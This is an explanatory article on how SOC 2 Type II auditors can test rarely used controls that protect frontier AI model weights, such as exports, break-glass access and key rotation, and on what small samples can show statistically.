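# Testing rarely used model-weight security controls in a SOC 2 Type II audit

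## How a Type II audit works, and which weight-security events are rare

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a service company protects its systems and the data it handles. Customers ask for these reports because they cannot inspect every supplier themselves, so companies that sell access to AI models provide them. The opinion covers the company's controls, which are the procedures and automatic mechanisms it uses to reduce risk, such as requiring a manager's approval before a new employee can log in.

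An auditor usually tests a control by examining a sample of the times people used it. This works well for controls in daily use. But some of the controls that protect a frontier AI developer's model weights may be used only twice a year or not at all, which leaves the auditor with little or nothing to sample.

### What the auditor gives an opinion on

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, maintains the framework but does not issue the reports. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* describes them as services that certified public accountants may provide, so an accounting firm signs each one. The firm follows AICPA's attestation standards. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) explains that one section of these standards applies to every engagement and an additional section applies to examinations,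 such as SOC 2.

The auditor judges the controls against the trust services criteria, which AICPA groups under security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Each criterion describes an outcome and has a code such as CC6.1. Under each one, AICPA lists "points of focus", characteristics that help a company and its auditor decide whether the company has achieved the outcome. AICPA (2022) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the criteria do not require any specific set of controls. Each company identifies its own risks and designs its own controls to address them, and the auditor tests the controls in the company's description. If a developer's description contains no control over copying model files to a new data center, a reader can learn very little about such copying from a clean opinion. However, an auditor who thinks the developer cannot meet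 the criteria without such a control should object to the design.

The codes may soon change. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reported that the AICPA has proposed reorganizing the criteria for engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. The draft adds points of focus on AI governance, data poisoning, prompt manipulation and several other AI topics, but Umesh's list does not include the theft of model weights.

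*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Labor Department's website, sets out the parts of a Type II report. The company describes its system and signs an assertion that the description is accurate, that its controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively throughout a stated period. The auditor then gives an opinion on the same matters and lists the tests and their results.

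A control's design and operation can fail separately. CAS Assurance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022) calls a design suitable if the control would achieve its purpose when operated as intended. Operating effectiveness means that competent people, or a system, carried out the control consistently. Moschella's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion* gives an example of a design failure in which a company periodically reviews who has access to a system, but the query behind the review leaves out vendors. Staff could complete every review on time without seeing any vendor accounts.

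A Type I examination covers only the description and the design, on a single date. One example is METR's *System and Organization Controls Report*, which concerns the computer platform the nonprofit uses to evaluate AI models for catastrophic risks. The accounting firm Insight Assurance signed it in December 2025 and found the design suitable as of August 1 of that year, "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The report lists many controls but includes no tests of whether anyone carried them out. A Type II examination includes those tests and covers a period of time. According to Baker Tilly (2024), an accounting firm, the period is typically at least three months, and 12 months for a company that renews its report regularly.

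Both types of opinion offer "reasonable assurance", which the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022) described as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". The phrase does not correspond to a set percentage. It also applies twice in a SOC 2 opinion. As METR's report words it, the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the controls give reasonable assurance that the company will keep its commitments. An intruder can therefore break in during a period for which the auditor properly gave a clean opinion. Insight Assurance listed human error and the circumvention of controls among the limits of any system of controls, and warned that conditions may change after the date of the opinion.

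### From population to result

Auditors test a control in four ways. Inquiry means asking the people who run the control how it works, and observation means watching them run it. Inspection means examining the evidence the control leaves, such as approval tickets, logs and settings. In reperformance, the most thorough of the four, the auditor carries out the control again and compares the result with the company's.

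These methods differ in strength. Inquiry depends on the memory and candor of the person answering, so auditors combine it with another method. Observation is direct, but it covers only one moment, and staff know they are being watched. Records cover the whole period, but a recorded approval does not prove that the approver read the request. Reperformance can show that a rule gives the right result, so it suits calculations and automated checks better than human judgment.

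Moschella gives the example of a common control, in which a company requires approval for every new user account before activation. The auditor obtains a list of all users who received access during the period. This list is the population, meaning every occasion on which the control should have operated. The auditor then selects a sample of accounts from the list and asks for evidence that each was approved before it was activated.

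Suppose the list has 180 accounts and the auditor picks 25, following the firm's rules on sample size. For 24 of them, a ticket shows approval before activation. The manager approved the other account two days late. This is a deviation, meaning that the control did not operate as described. The auditor asks why it happened, decides whether the control was still effective over the period, and records the test and its result in the report.

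The list of accounts has to come from the system that creates them. An auditor who built the list from approval tickets would find an approval every time, because an account created without approval has no ticket.

Auditors should also fit their tests to the client. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. These engagements do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). A stock list of tests for new accounts and software changes would probably miss the events that put a model's weights at risk.

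### Model weights and the events that endanger them

Training a model adjusts its weights, the numbers that together hold what it has learned. A large model has billions of them or more, stored in files. Someone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

A company can cancel a stolen password and issue another, but a developer cannot disable a stolen copy of its model weights or find out how many further copies exist. The stolen copy runs as well as the original, and changing the encryption keys afterwards protects only the files that the developer still holds. A fast response may stop a transfer halfway, but once a complete copy has left, the loss is permanent. So while a company can usually correct a deviation such as one late approval among 25 new accounts the next day, a single unapproved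 export of weights may be the loss that the control existed to prevent.

Most access to weights is routine. The servers that answer users' requests load the weights into memory each time they start, which at a large developer can happen many times a day. Software does this under fixed permissions, without a person deciding on each load, so an auditor can test the permissions and then look for changes to them. These loads should stay out of the population for the rare events. If a list mixed 100,000 automatic loads with three exports, a random sample of 25 would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of including an export.

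This section covers weight-access events, in which a person, or a process that a person started, gains privileged access to the weights, copies them or moves them. Privileged access means rights beyond an ordinary user's, enough to read or change the weight files. Break-glass access is privileged access for emergencies. It bypasses the normal approval route, and someone reviews it afterwards. Two other rare events, key rotation and the response to a suspected theft, help to protect the weights but involve no planned access to them. Key rotation replaces a cryptographic key with a new one. It is most delicate for a root key, which encrypts the keys that encrypt the weight files.

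The table gives a typical control for each event. A developer may well have designed different ones.

| Event | What sets it off | Control meant to govern it | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged human access | An engineer needs to repair or study the files directly | A second person approves the request, the access expires after a set time, and the system logs the session | CC6.1, with CC6.3 |
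| Export to a new site | The developer opens a data center or gives a partner a copy | Named officers approve the destination, and the files travel encrypted | CC6.7, with CC6.1 |
| Break-glass access | An outage or attack makes the normal approval route unusable | Use of the emergency credentials raises an alarm, and a reviewer examines the session afterwards | CC6.1, with CC6.3 |
| Rotation of a root encryption key | A date in the calendar, or a suspicion that someone has obtained the key | Several custodians together create the new key and retire the old one | CC6.1 |
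| Response to a suspected theft | An alert, a tip or an unexplained transfer | Staff assess the alert, contain the intrusion and restore systems under a written plan | CC7.3 to CC7.5 |

None of these criteria mentions model weights, so matching events to them takes some interpretation. CC6.1 covers access security for "protected information assets", which clearly include weights. Under CC6.3, a company should authorize access by role, give people only the access they need, and divide sensitive duties among them. CC6.7 limits the transmission, movement and removal of information to authorized users and processes, so it is the closest fit for an export.

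Key rotation and emergency access match the criteria less closely. The points of focus that AICPA attached to its 2022 letter include protecting encryption keys during generation, storage, use and destruction. They don't mention rotation by name, though it involves generating one key and retiring another. (AICPA revised the points of focus that year, but METR's later report quotes CC6.1 itself in the same words.) AICPA also included a point of focus on emergencies under CC8.1, the criterion for changes to systems. It applies when an engineer uses emergency access to alter something. If the engineer only reads or copies the weights, the auditor has to use the access criteria instead.

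The incident criteria apply in sequence. CC7.3 covers evaluating a security event to decide whether it is an incident, CC7.4 covers responding to the incident, and CC7.5 covers recovering from it. A false alarm therefore lets the auditor test the evaluation, but not containment or recovery.

How often weight-access events occur depends on the developer. If researchers regularly copy weights to their own machines, these events are common and the auditor can use ordinary sampling. A developer that has closed off nearly all direct access is probably safer, but its auditor has fewer events to examine.

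### Scheduled and triggered events

Scheduled rotation is the simplest of these events to check because the auditor knows in advance how many to expect. If the policy requires a rotation every March, a 12-month audit period should contain one, and a missing rotation is a deviation. But a three-month period has only about a one-in-four chance of including an annual rotation.

Exports and ordinary requests for privileged access depend on business needs. The auditor cannot predict their number but can sometimes check it against other facts. For instance, if a new data center has started serving a model, a copy of the weights must have reached it.

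Break-glass access, emergency key rotation and the response to a theft happen only when something goes wrong, and a count of zero for them is hard to interpret. There may have been no event that called for the control, which is a non-occurrence. But an intruder may also have copied the weights unnoticed, or an engineer may have used the emergency account without reporting it. If the auditor's list of events comes from the company's own incident tickets, it is empty in all three cases.

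METR's report contains both a scheduled control and a triggered one. METR commits to testing its incident response plan at least once a year, and to logging, tracking and resolving security incidents. It also stated that no significant incident had affected its services since August 1, 2025. If a Type II examination had covered the months up to the signing in December, the auditor could have looked for the annual test, provided it fell due in that time. But the auditor would have had no handling of a significant incident to examine, and so could not have begun the procedure that works for new user accounts. What can an auditor conclude about a control that a company used twice in the period, once, or never?

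## What auditing standards and firm policies say about rarely used controls

When a company uses a control only a few times a year, accounting firms commonly test between one and four of those uses. If the company never needed the control, the auditor can report that there was nothing to test and may still give a clean opinion. The small samples come from audits of financial statements, where the auditor has other ways to detect problems, but an auditor of security controls often has fewer of them.

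### The rules that apply to a SOC 2 examination

The AICPA's attestation standards have the prefix AT-C. According to SCH Group's *A Comprehensive Guide to SOC Reports* (2021), every SOC examination follows AT-C 105, the general section, and AT-C 205, the section on examinations. A SOC 1 examination, which concerns controls over financial reporting, also follows AT-C 320. The Type II report of ANS (2025), a managed services company, covers the 12 months to July 31, 2025, and cites AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 on its title page.

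Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* gives the auditor's first objective as obtaining reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement. For a frontier AI developer, a misstatement could be the claim that two officers approved every export of weights, when one officer approved some of them alone. It is material if it could influence the people who rely on the report. AT-C 205 also covers tests of controls and sampling, each under its own heading in O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*. The auditor still has to decide how many items to test, and firms use material written for financial audits to make that decision.

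AU-C 530 is the AICPA's sampling standard for audits of financial statements. The standard defines sampling as the "selection and evaluation of less than 100 percent of the population", in the expectation that the selected items represent the whole (quoted in Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015, *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*). By this definition, an auditor who tests all three of a year's exports is not sampling. The test therefore has no sampling risk, which is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the whole population would give.

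The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2315*, in force since 1983, separates sampling risk from nonsampling risk, which remains even when the auditor examines every item. In PCAOB's example, an auditor asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books. The auditor will not discover a debt that the company never recorded, however many customers reply. Similarly, examining every recorded export of model weights will not reveal an export that was never recorded.

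Neither AU-C 530 nor AS 2315 binds a SOC 2 auditor, but accountants borrow from them because the task is similar. This has a precedent in PCAOB's *AT Section 601 paragraph 48*, which until the end of 2016 told accountants examining a company's compliance to consider the sampling standard for financial audits.

AICPA also publishes guides, which have less force than its standards. The preface to AICPA's *Assessing and Responding to Audit Risk in a Financial Statement Audit* (2012) describes the auditing guidance in such books as recommendations. An auditor of financial statements has to consider the relevant guides, and one who departs from them should document how the audit still met the standards. AICPA's guide to audit sampling is one of these guides. A separate book, AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), helps accountants interpret the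 attestation standards for SOC 2 engagements.

The binding sections may change under a draft revision that AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published in February 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* lists AT-C 105 and 205 among the sections affected. The board received 23 responses by the June 30 deadline, according to AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). If the board approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, though firms may adopt it earlier, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*.

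### How auditors choose a sample size

The sample size for a frequently used control depends on three inputs. The first is the tolerable deviation rate, the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The second is the number of deviations the auditor expects in the sample, usually zero. The third is the confidence level the auditor chooses. At 90% confidence, a control that fails at the tolerable rate should have no more than a 10% chance of passing the test.

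If the population is large and the auditor expects no deviations, the sample size comes from a simple formula. If a control fails on a share *t* of occasions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen occasions show no failures is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. With a tolerable rate of 10% and 90% confidence, the auditor needs a sample of 22, the smallest that brings this chance below 10% (0.9²² is about 0.098). With a tolerable rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 59.

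The formula does not include population size, so a sample of 22 gives the auditor about as much evidence about 100,000 approvals as about 1,000. In a table of factors for direct tests of account balances, the PCAOB says population size has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. A developer's list of weight exports is probably very small, so the auditor cannot use the formula as it stands.

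Christensen and colleagues asked sampling experts at the national offices of the Big 4 and two other international firms which inputs they used in financial audits. Five gave figures. Four used a confidence level of 90% or a range of 90% to 95%, and the fifth gave a range of 60% to 90%. Tolerable deviation rates ranged from 5% to 10%. All five typically planned for zero deviations, although one sometimes allowed for a single deviation.

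From these answers, Christensen and colleagues calculated sample sizes of 22 to 59. That range excludes the lowest confidence level, 60%, at which the same formula gives a sample of nine for a tolerable rate of 10%. The researchers suggest that firms could use confidence below 90% in audits that do not include a separate opinion on internal control. A SOC 2 report consists largely of an opinion on controls, so this reasoning supports using the upper part of the range.

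The survey is more than ten years old, and the firms may have changed their policies since. Linford & Co, an accounting firm that performs SOC examinations, last updated its published sampling guidance in April 2025. For populations of 250 or more, the firm aims for at least 90% confidence. In its example, all 389 employees of a company should have attended security training, and the auditor starts by testing 25 of them. If one missed the training, the auditor expands the sample to 40, and after a second deviation, to 60. After a third, the auditor stops and concludes that the control did not operate effectively.

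Expanding the sample after a deviation makes it easier for a poor control to pass. If the true deviation rate in a large population is 10%, the first 25 items will all be clean about 7% of the time. The two further opportunities to pass raise the control's overall chance of passing to about 12%, which exceeds the 10% that 90% confidence allows at that deviation rate.

The large firms disagreed about this practice. Two told Christensen and colleagues that an audit team could double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appeared. Another said its teams typically did not expand a sample because they would probably keep finding deviations. Those teams more often did additional testing of the accounts instead.

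Neither approach helps much with rare weight-access events. If a developer exported its weights three times and one export lacked approval, the auditor has no more exports to add to the sample and no account balance to check.

### Tables for rarely used controls

For rarely used controls, firms have tables that set the number of tests by how often the control operates. A common version sets one test for an annual control, two for a quarterly control and two to four for a monthly one. To test a monthly reconciliation, Linford & Co's auditor picks three months of the year and checks that someone completed the work and a manager reviewed it. The control fails if there is a deviation in any of the three months. This is stricter than the rule for large populations, under which a control can pass with two deviations, but the auditor will find a deviation only if it occurred in one of the months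 selected.

The table below compares the common sample sizes with those the auditor would need for 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 10%. For a large population, these inputs produce a sample of 22.

| How often the control operates | Uses in 12 months | Uses commonly tested | Uses needed for 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annually | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 4 |
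| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 4 | 8 |

One failure in four quarters is a deviation rate of 25%, well above the tolerable rate. An auditor who tests two quarters has a 50% chance of missing the failure, and has to test all four to be 90% confident of catching it. For a monthly control, the tolerable rate allows one failure in 12 but not two. If the control failed in two months, testing three months would catch at least one failure about 45% of the time, so the auditor needs to test eight for 90% confidence.

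The frequency tables therefore do not rest on the statistics that justify samples of 22 or 25. The annual row agrees with those statistics only because the auditor tests the entire population. Some firms set higher minimums elsewhere in the same audit. Most of the six firms in the 2015 survey set minimum sample sizes for small populations when testing account balances directly, and Christensen and colleagues give 5 and 10 as examples.

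Exports and emergency access add a difficulty because they do not follow a calendar. A developer might export its weights four times in the month it opens a data center and not again that year. The auditor has to count the events before choosing a row. For four exports, the auditor would probably use the quarterly row and test two, even though all four happened in one month. If one of the four exports went to a partner without approval, the auditor would have an even chance of missing it.

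Testing all four recorded exports would be better and would add little to the cost of the audit. The PCAOB has a similar rule for account balances. Auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting some sampling risk, such as one large enough to cause a material misstatement by itself. A single unapproved export could give away the whole model, so auditors should test every recorded export for the same reason.

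Some other parts of AS 2315 have a larger effect when there are few events:

- If the auditor cannot examine a selected item, or use a suitable alternative test, it ordinarily counts as a deviation. One lost approval record among three exports gives a deviation rate of 33%.
- When it takes two or more controls together to reduce a risk, the auditor should evaluate them as a single procedure. An export that needs both approval and encryption fails if either is missing.
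- The auditor should consider the cause of a deviation as well as its frequency. An officer who misunderstood the approval form presents a different problem from one who deliberately avoided it.
- Sampling generally does not suit controls that depend on dividing duties among people and leave no documentary evidence. If several custodians create a root key together and keep no record, the auditor has to be there to see it.

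Readers of a report may not learn how many events there were. An older rule for reports on service companies, kept in the PCAOB's archive, required auditors to say whether they tested a sample or every item, but not how many items there were. Under such a rule, "a sample of export approvals" could mean two out of four or 25 out of 400.

### Why a financial auditor can accept a small sample

In a financial audit, testing controls is one step toward an opinion on the accounts. PCAOB's *AS 2201* explains that good evidence about controls ordinarily lets the auditor do less of the other work, including substantive tests, which check the amounts in the accounts directly. An auditor who has tested only three of a company's 12 monthly bank reconciliations can also ask the bank for the year-end balance. If the reconciliations were poor and the company's recorded balance is wrong, the bank's reply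 should reveal the error.

PCAOB sets out the relationship in a formula:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk the auditor will accept that a material error remains undetected in the accounts. IR is the risk that such an error arises, and CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it. AP is the risk that the auditor's analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, also fail to catch it. TD is the risk the auditor can then accept that the detailed substantive test will miss the error. The PCAOB offers the formula as an aid to judgment, since it does not include every factor.

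Suppose the auditor will accept an overall risk of 5% and assumes the worst about the likelihood of an error, so IR is 1. If the controls would miss half of such errors and the analytical procedures would miss 30% of them, TD is 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. The detailed test can be fairly weak because the other checks would catch most errors. If the auditor couldn't rely on controls or analytical procedures, TD would be only 5%, and the test would need a much larger sample.

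PCAOB applies similar logic to tests of controls. An auditor who wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone might set a tolerable deviation rate of 5% or less, while one who also questions staff or watches the control in use might accept 10% or more. In a footnote, PCAOB warns that risk levels used for sampling in other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit includes many interrelated tests. For the same reason, sample sizes that suit a financial audit may be too small for an examination with fewer supporting tests.

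A deviation also has different consequences in a financial audit than in a SOC 2 examination. The PCAOB points out that a payment without a recorded approval may still have been proper, so deviations usually outnumber the errors they cause in the accounts. The financial auditor mainly wants to know whether the accounts are right. The SOC 2 auditor is giving an opinion on the control, so the missing approval is itself evidence against it.

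How much evidence a SOC 2 auditor has beyond the sampled exports depends on how the developer built the control. Suppose the storage system refuses to release weight files until two officers have approved the transfer in the software. The auditor can inspect that setting, check whether anyone changed it during the period and attempt a transfer with only one approval. These tests cover every transfer through that system, so one or two real exports may be enough to confirm that the rule works in practice. But if the officers approve exports by email and an engineer then copies the files by hand, no software enforces the rule, and the sample of exports is most of the evidence. The auditor then has little reason to accept the small sample sizes in the frequency tables.

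### When nothing called for the control

A Type II examination can also include controls that never operated. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2018) covers them in paragraph 3.156, listed as "Controls That Did Not Need to Operate During the Period" in the contents published by World of Books. The paragraph number has probably changed in later editions. Material on outside specialists began at paragraph 3.178 in 2018, but Unified Compliance's *Review the subject matter expert's findings* cites paragraph 3.209 of what appears to be a newer edition for it.

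The words "did not need to" exclude a control that should have operated but did not. An annual key rotation therefore qualifies only if its due date falls outside the audit period, and a review of break-glass access qualifies only if nobody used the emergency account.

Because management's assertion covers the whole period, management needs to identify any control that did not operate and explain that the circumstances requiring it never arose. The auditor should check that explanation against evidence beyond the company's word, then state in the report that the control did not operate, so its operation could not be tested. The auditor can still assess the control's design. A clean opinion may therefore cover some controls by design alone, and readers have to check the list of tests to find out which ones.

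In *Attestation of non-occurrence*, Strike Graph, which sells compliance software, offers a template companies can use to document that they had no data breach during the audit period, or no departing employee whose access they needed to remove. Strike Graph tells customers that the auditor may report being unable to test the control, and that this is not a failure and does not harm the report's conclusion.

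A signed statement that no event occurred is weak evidence, because the person who signs it may not know about every event. If the statement says that no employees left, the auditor can check it against payroll records. A statement that no files were stolen is much harder to confirm, because the company has no equivalent list of everyone who has taken its files.

An unused control's effect on the auditor's opinion should depend on which other controls support the same criterion. If a developer has a dozen controls under CC6.1, the access criterion, and uses 11 of them every week, an unused break-glass procedure leaves a small gap. But CC7.5, which covers recovery from incidents, may depend almost entirely on a plan that nobody has needed. Unless the developer tested that plan during the audit period, the auditor has very little evidence that the people responsible for it could carry it out.

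### Evidence from earlier periods

An auditor who finds no exports this year may know that the company handled three correctly last year. For financial audits, the accounting firm Armanino's *Why and How Auditors Assess Internal Controls* explains that an auditor evaluating the design of controls may use results from previous periods, but should first determine whether anything has changed that affects the relevance of those results.

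A Type II opinion on operating effectiveness leaves less room to rely on earlier evidence, because it covers a stated period. An export 14 months ago can show that the procedure was workable and that staff once followed it, but not that they followed it this year, when the company may have had different officers, new storage systems or a rush to open a data center. If the control did not operate this year, the earlier export does not count as a successful test for this year.

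Evidence from earlier periods is still useful for planning. If a reviewer examined last year's only break-glass session three weeks late, the auditor knows to ask what the company changed and to look closely at the next session. Earlier results can also help the auditor predict how many deviations will occur.

Customers can combine evidence from several audit periods more freely than the auditor can. A customer with five consecutive annual reports, each showing one key rotation with no exceptions, has evidence about five rotations. But the staff and equipment may differ between reports, and a rotation that no auditor examined could have happened in a gap between audit periods.

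## What a handful of clean events can prove statistically

Suppose a developer exported its model weights four times last year, and the auditor found the required approvals every time. If the list of exports is complete, the approval control worked throughout the year. The auditor can be much less certain about how well it will work next year, because a process that fails half the time would still produce four clean exports in a row about 6% of the time.

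A Type II opinion covers only the past period, but a customer deciding whether to trust the developer cares mostly about the next export. Having so few events is therefore a far bigger problem for the customer than for the auditor.

### Whether the control worked throughout the period

Suppose a period contains N exports, one of which involved a deviation, and the auditor picks n of the exports at random. The sample has an n/N chance of including the export with the deviation, so the chance of missing it is 1 − n/N. That chance is 50% when the auditor tests two of four exports and 75% when the auditor tests three of 12.

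The chance of missing a deviation falls to zero when the auditor tests every event. The formula auditors use for large populations, (1 − *t*)ⁿ, where *t* is the deviation rate and *n* is the number of events tested, never reaches zero because it assumes an infinite population. If one of four exports is a deviation, the formula gives a 32% chance of missing it even after the auditor has tested all four.

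A census tests every event, so it requires no confidence level or assumptions about how deviations arise. Nonsampling risk remains. For example, the list of events may be incomplete, or someone may have convincingly backdated an approval.

### How reliable the process is

The auditor needs a model of the process to say anything about future exports. In the simplest model, every export has the same unknown probability *p* of a deviation, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of *n* clean exports in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

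The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher deviation rate, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The table also gives the 90% confidence bound, which uses 0.10 instead of 0.05.

| Clean events | Time needed at four a year | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 90% confidence |
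|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 6 months | 78% | 68% |
| 4 | 1 year | 53% | 44% |
| 12 | 3 years | 22% | 17% |
| 25 | 6 years | 11% | 9% |
| 59 | 15 years | 5% | 4% |
| 299 | 75 years | 1% | 0.8% |

A single clean event, such as an annual key rotation, is consistent with almost any failure rate. A developer that exports its weights four times a year would need about 75 years of clean exports to show with 95% confidence that the control fails at most 1% of the time.

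Auditors already use these figures for larger samples. McGraw Hill reprints a table from the AICPA's audit sampling guide that gives a bound of 11.3% for 25 clean items and 4.9% for 60. One deviation among the 25 raises the bound to 17.7%. The table assumes a large population and starts at 20 items, so it doesn't cover an audit with only four exports.

Doctors have a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that a complication never seen in *n* operations could still have a risk of up to 3/*n*. The paper recommends this rule for more than 30 cases, and it works badly for rare weight-access events. For four events it gives 75% instead of 53%, and for two it gives an impossible 150%.

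The bound also depends on a conventional choice of probability. A note from the University of York uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the bound for four clean events from 53% to 60%. An auditor or customer who quotes a bound should therefore state the probability too.

These bounds are not estimates of how often the control fails. A competent developer's deviation rate is probably well below 53%, but showing that requires evidence beyond the four exports.

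### Periods with no events

If a control never operated, *n* is zero. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so even a control that always fails would be certain to show no deviations, and the upper bound on its deviation rate is 100%.

The Poisson model gives the chance of a period with no events. It assumes that events occur independently at a steady average rate. If *r* is the average number of events a year and *t* is the length of the period in years, that chance is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718.

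| Average events a year | No events in 3 months | No events in 6 months | No events in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 2 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 37% | 14% | 2% |

A developer that averages two exports a year would have nothing to test in most three-month periods. Extending the period to 12 months makes an export likely, but an emergency procedure that staff use once every two years will still go unused more often than not.

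The same model can help an auditor judge whether a count of zero is plausible. If staff used break-glass access an average of six times a year in the past, the chance of a year with no uses is only about 0.2%. The auditor should then find out whether something changed or whether staff stopped reporting their use of the account. If the past average was two, a year with no uses would not be unusual.

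Real events often come in groups, which makes empty periods more common. For example, a developer that opens one data center a year on average, and exports its weights twice for each one, still averages two exports a year. Its chance of a year with no exports is 37%, compared with 14% if the exports were independent.

### Combining several periods

For a customer with five annual reports, each showing one clean key rotation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate falls from 95% after the first report to 45% after the fifth. For exports, four clean events a year over five years would bring the bound down to 14%.

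This calculation assumes *p* stayed the same for all five years. If the developer replaced its storage system after the third year, only the last eight exports may be relevant, which would raise the bound to 31%.

A customer might also combine different types of events. Suppose three exports and 22 requests for privileged access went through the same approval software and the same officers. Counting them as 25 approvals gives a bound of 11%. Combining them is reasonable for the software, which applies the same rule each time, but less convincing for the officers, who may read an unusual export request more carefully than a routine one, or approve it faster because a data center is waiting.

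Earlier deviations are harder to deal with. If an export lacked approval two years ago and the developer then fixed the cause, the developer may want to restart its count of clean exports. But the fix may not have worked, or may have created a new problem. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a more cautious rule from earlier research that keeps the failure in the record and assumes the fix made no difference. In their example, software must handle 4,602 requests without failure to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. If one request fails, the total rises to 9,229.

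### How much the answer depends on prior beliefs

The upper bounds so far use only the events, but an auditor may also have inspected the approval software or watched the same officers handle other requests. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about *p* before seeing the events, and then updates it with the events.

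The beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient prior for events that either succeed or fail. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), it represents about as much information as having seen *a* deviations in *a* + *b* events. After *n* clean events, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

Two customers who read the same report may start with different beliefs about the deviation rate. One knows nothing about the developer and uses a Beta(1, 1) prior, which makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The other has studied the developer's systems and uses a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has an average rate of 1%.

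| Evidence | Uninformed customer: average rate | Uninformed customer: 95% upper bound | Confident customer: average rate | Confident customer: 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any events | 50% | 95% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| After 4 clean events | 17% | 45% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| After 59 clean events | 1.6% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

After four clean exports, the uninformed customer's bound is still about 15 times the confident customer's. The exports lowered the confident customer's bound by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all of that customer's confidence came from the prior. Anyone relying on the 2.9% figure has to examine the reasons for choosing Beta(1, 99).

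Using a prior meant to contain no information does not avoid the problem, because statisticians have proposed several. Winkler and colleagues compared a family of them and found that after ten clean events, the upper bound ranged from almost zero to 23.8%. Some of these priors treat rates near 0% and 100% as the most likely. A few clean events rule out the rates near 100%, which leaves most of the remaining probability near zero.

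Winkler and colleagues recommend using all available knowledge and reporting the full range of uncertainty. They also warn that a cautious bound can lead to a less cautious decision. For example, one researcher's newborn daughter was the first baby in a screening program to test positive for a genetic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the upper bound for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% with a prior that reflected expert opinion about the test.

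A developer could make the same mistake with a theft alarm that has never gone off. If the developer's staff assume the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record, they will underestimate the chance that the first alert is real.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers have argued for decades about a similar problem with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and examines what a tester can conclude from a long run without failures.

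If the tester starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would need to have already seen a billion. A stronger prior shortens the test, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In one example, a tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 hours would have to believe before the test that the chance was already about 46%.

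After *n* clean exports, the uninformed customer with the Beta(1, 1) prior should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) to the next *m* all being clean. After four clean exports, for example, this customer should see an even chance that the next five will all be clean.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

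A developer can accept a failure rate for its exports far higher than one in a billion. But it has far fewer exports than an aircraft has hours of flight, too few to show even that the rate is below 1%.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception that could help a developer. If a system receives an input only once a month in normal use, but a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. Software that blocks exports with fewer than two approvals is one such system. An engineer could attempt 299 improper exports on a test copy in an afternoon, and if the software blocked them all, the upper bound on the failure rate for that type of attempt would be 1%.

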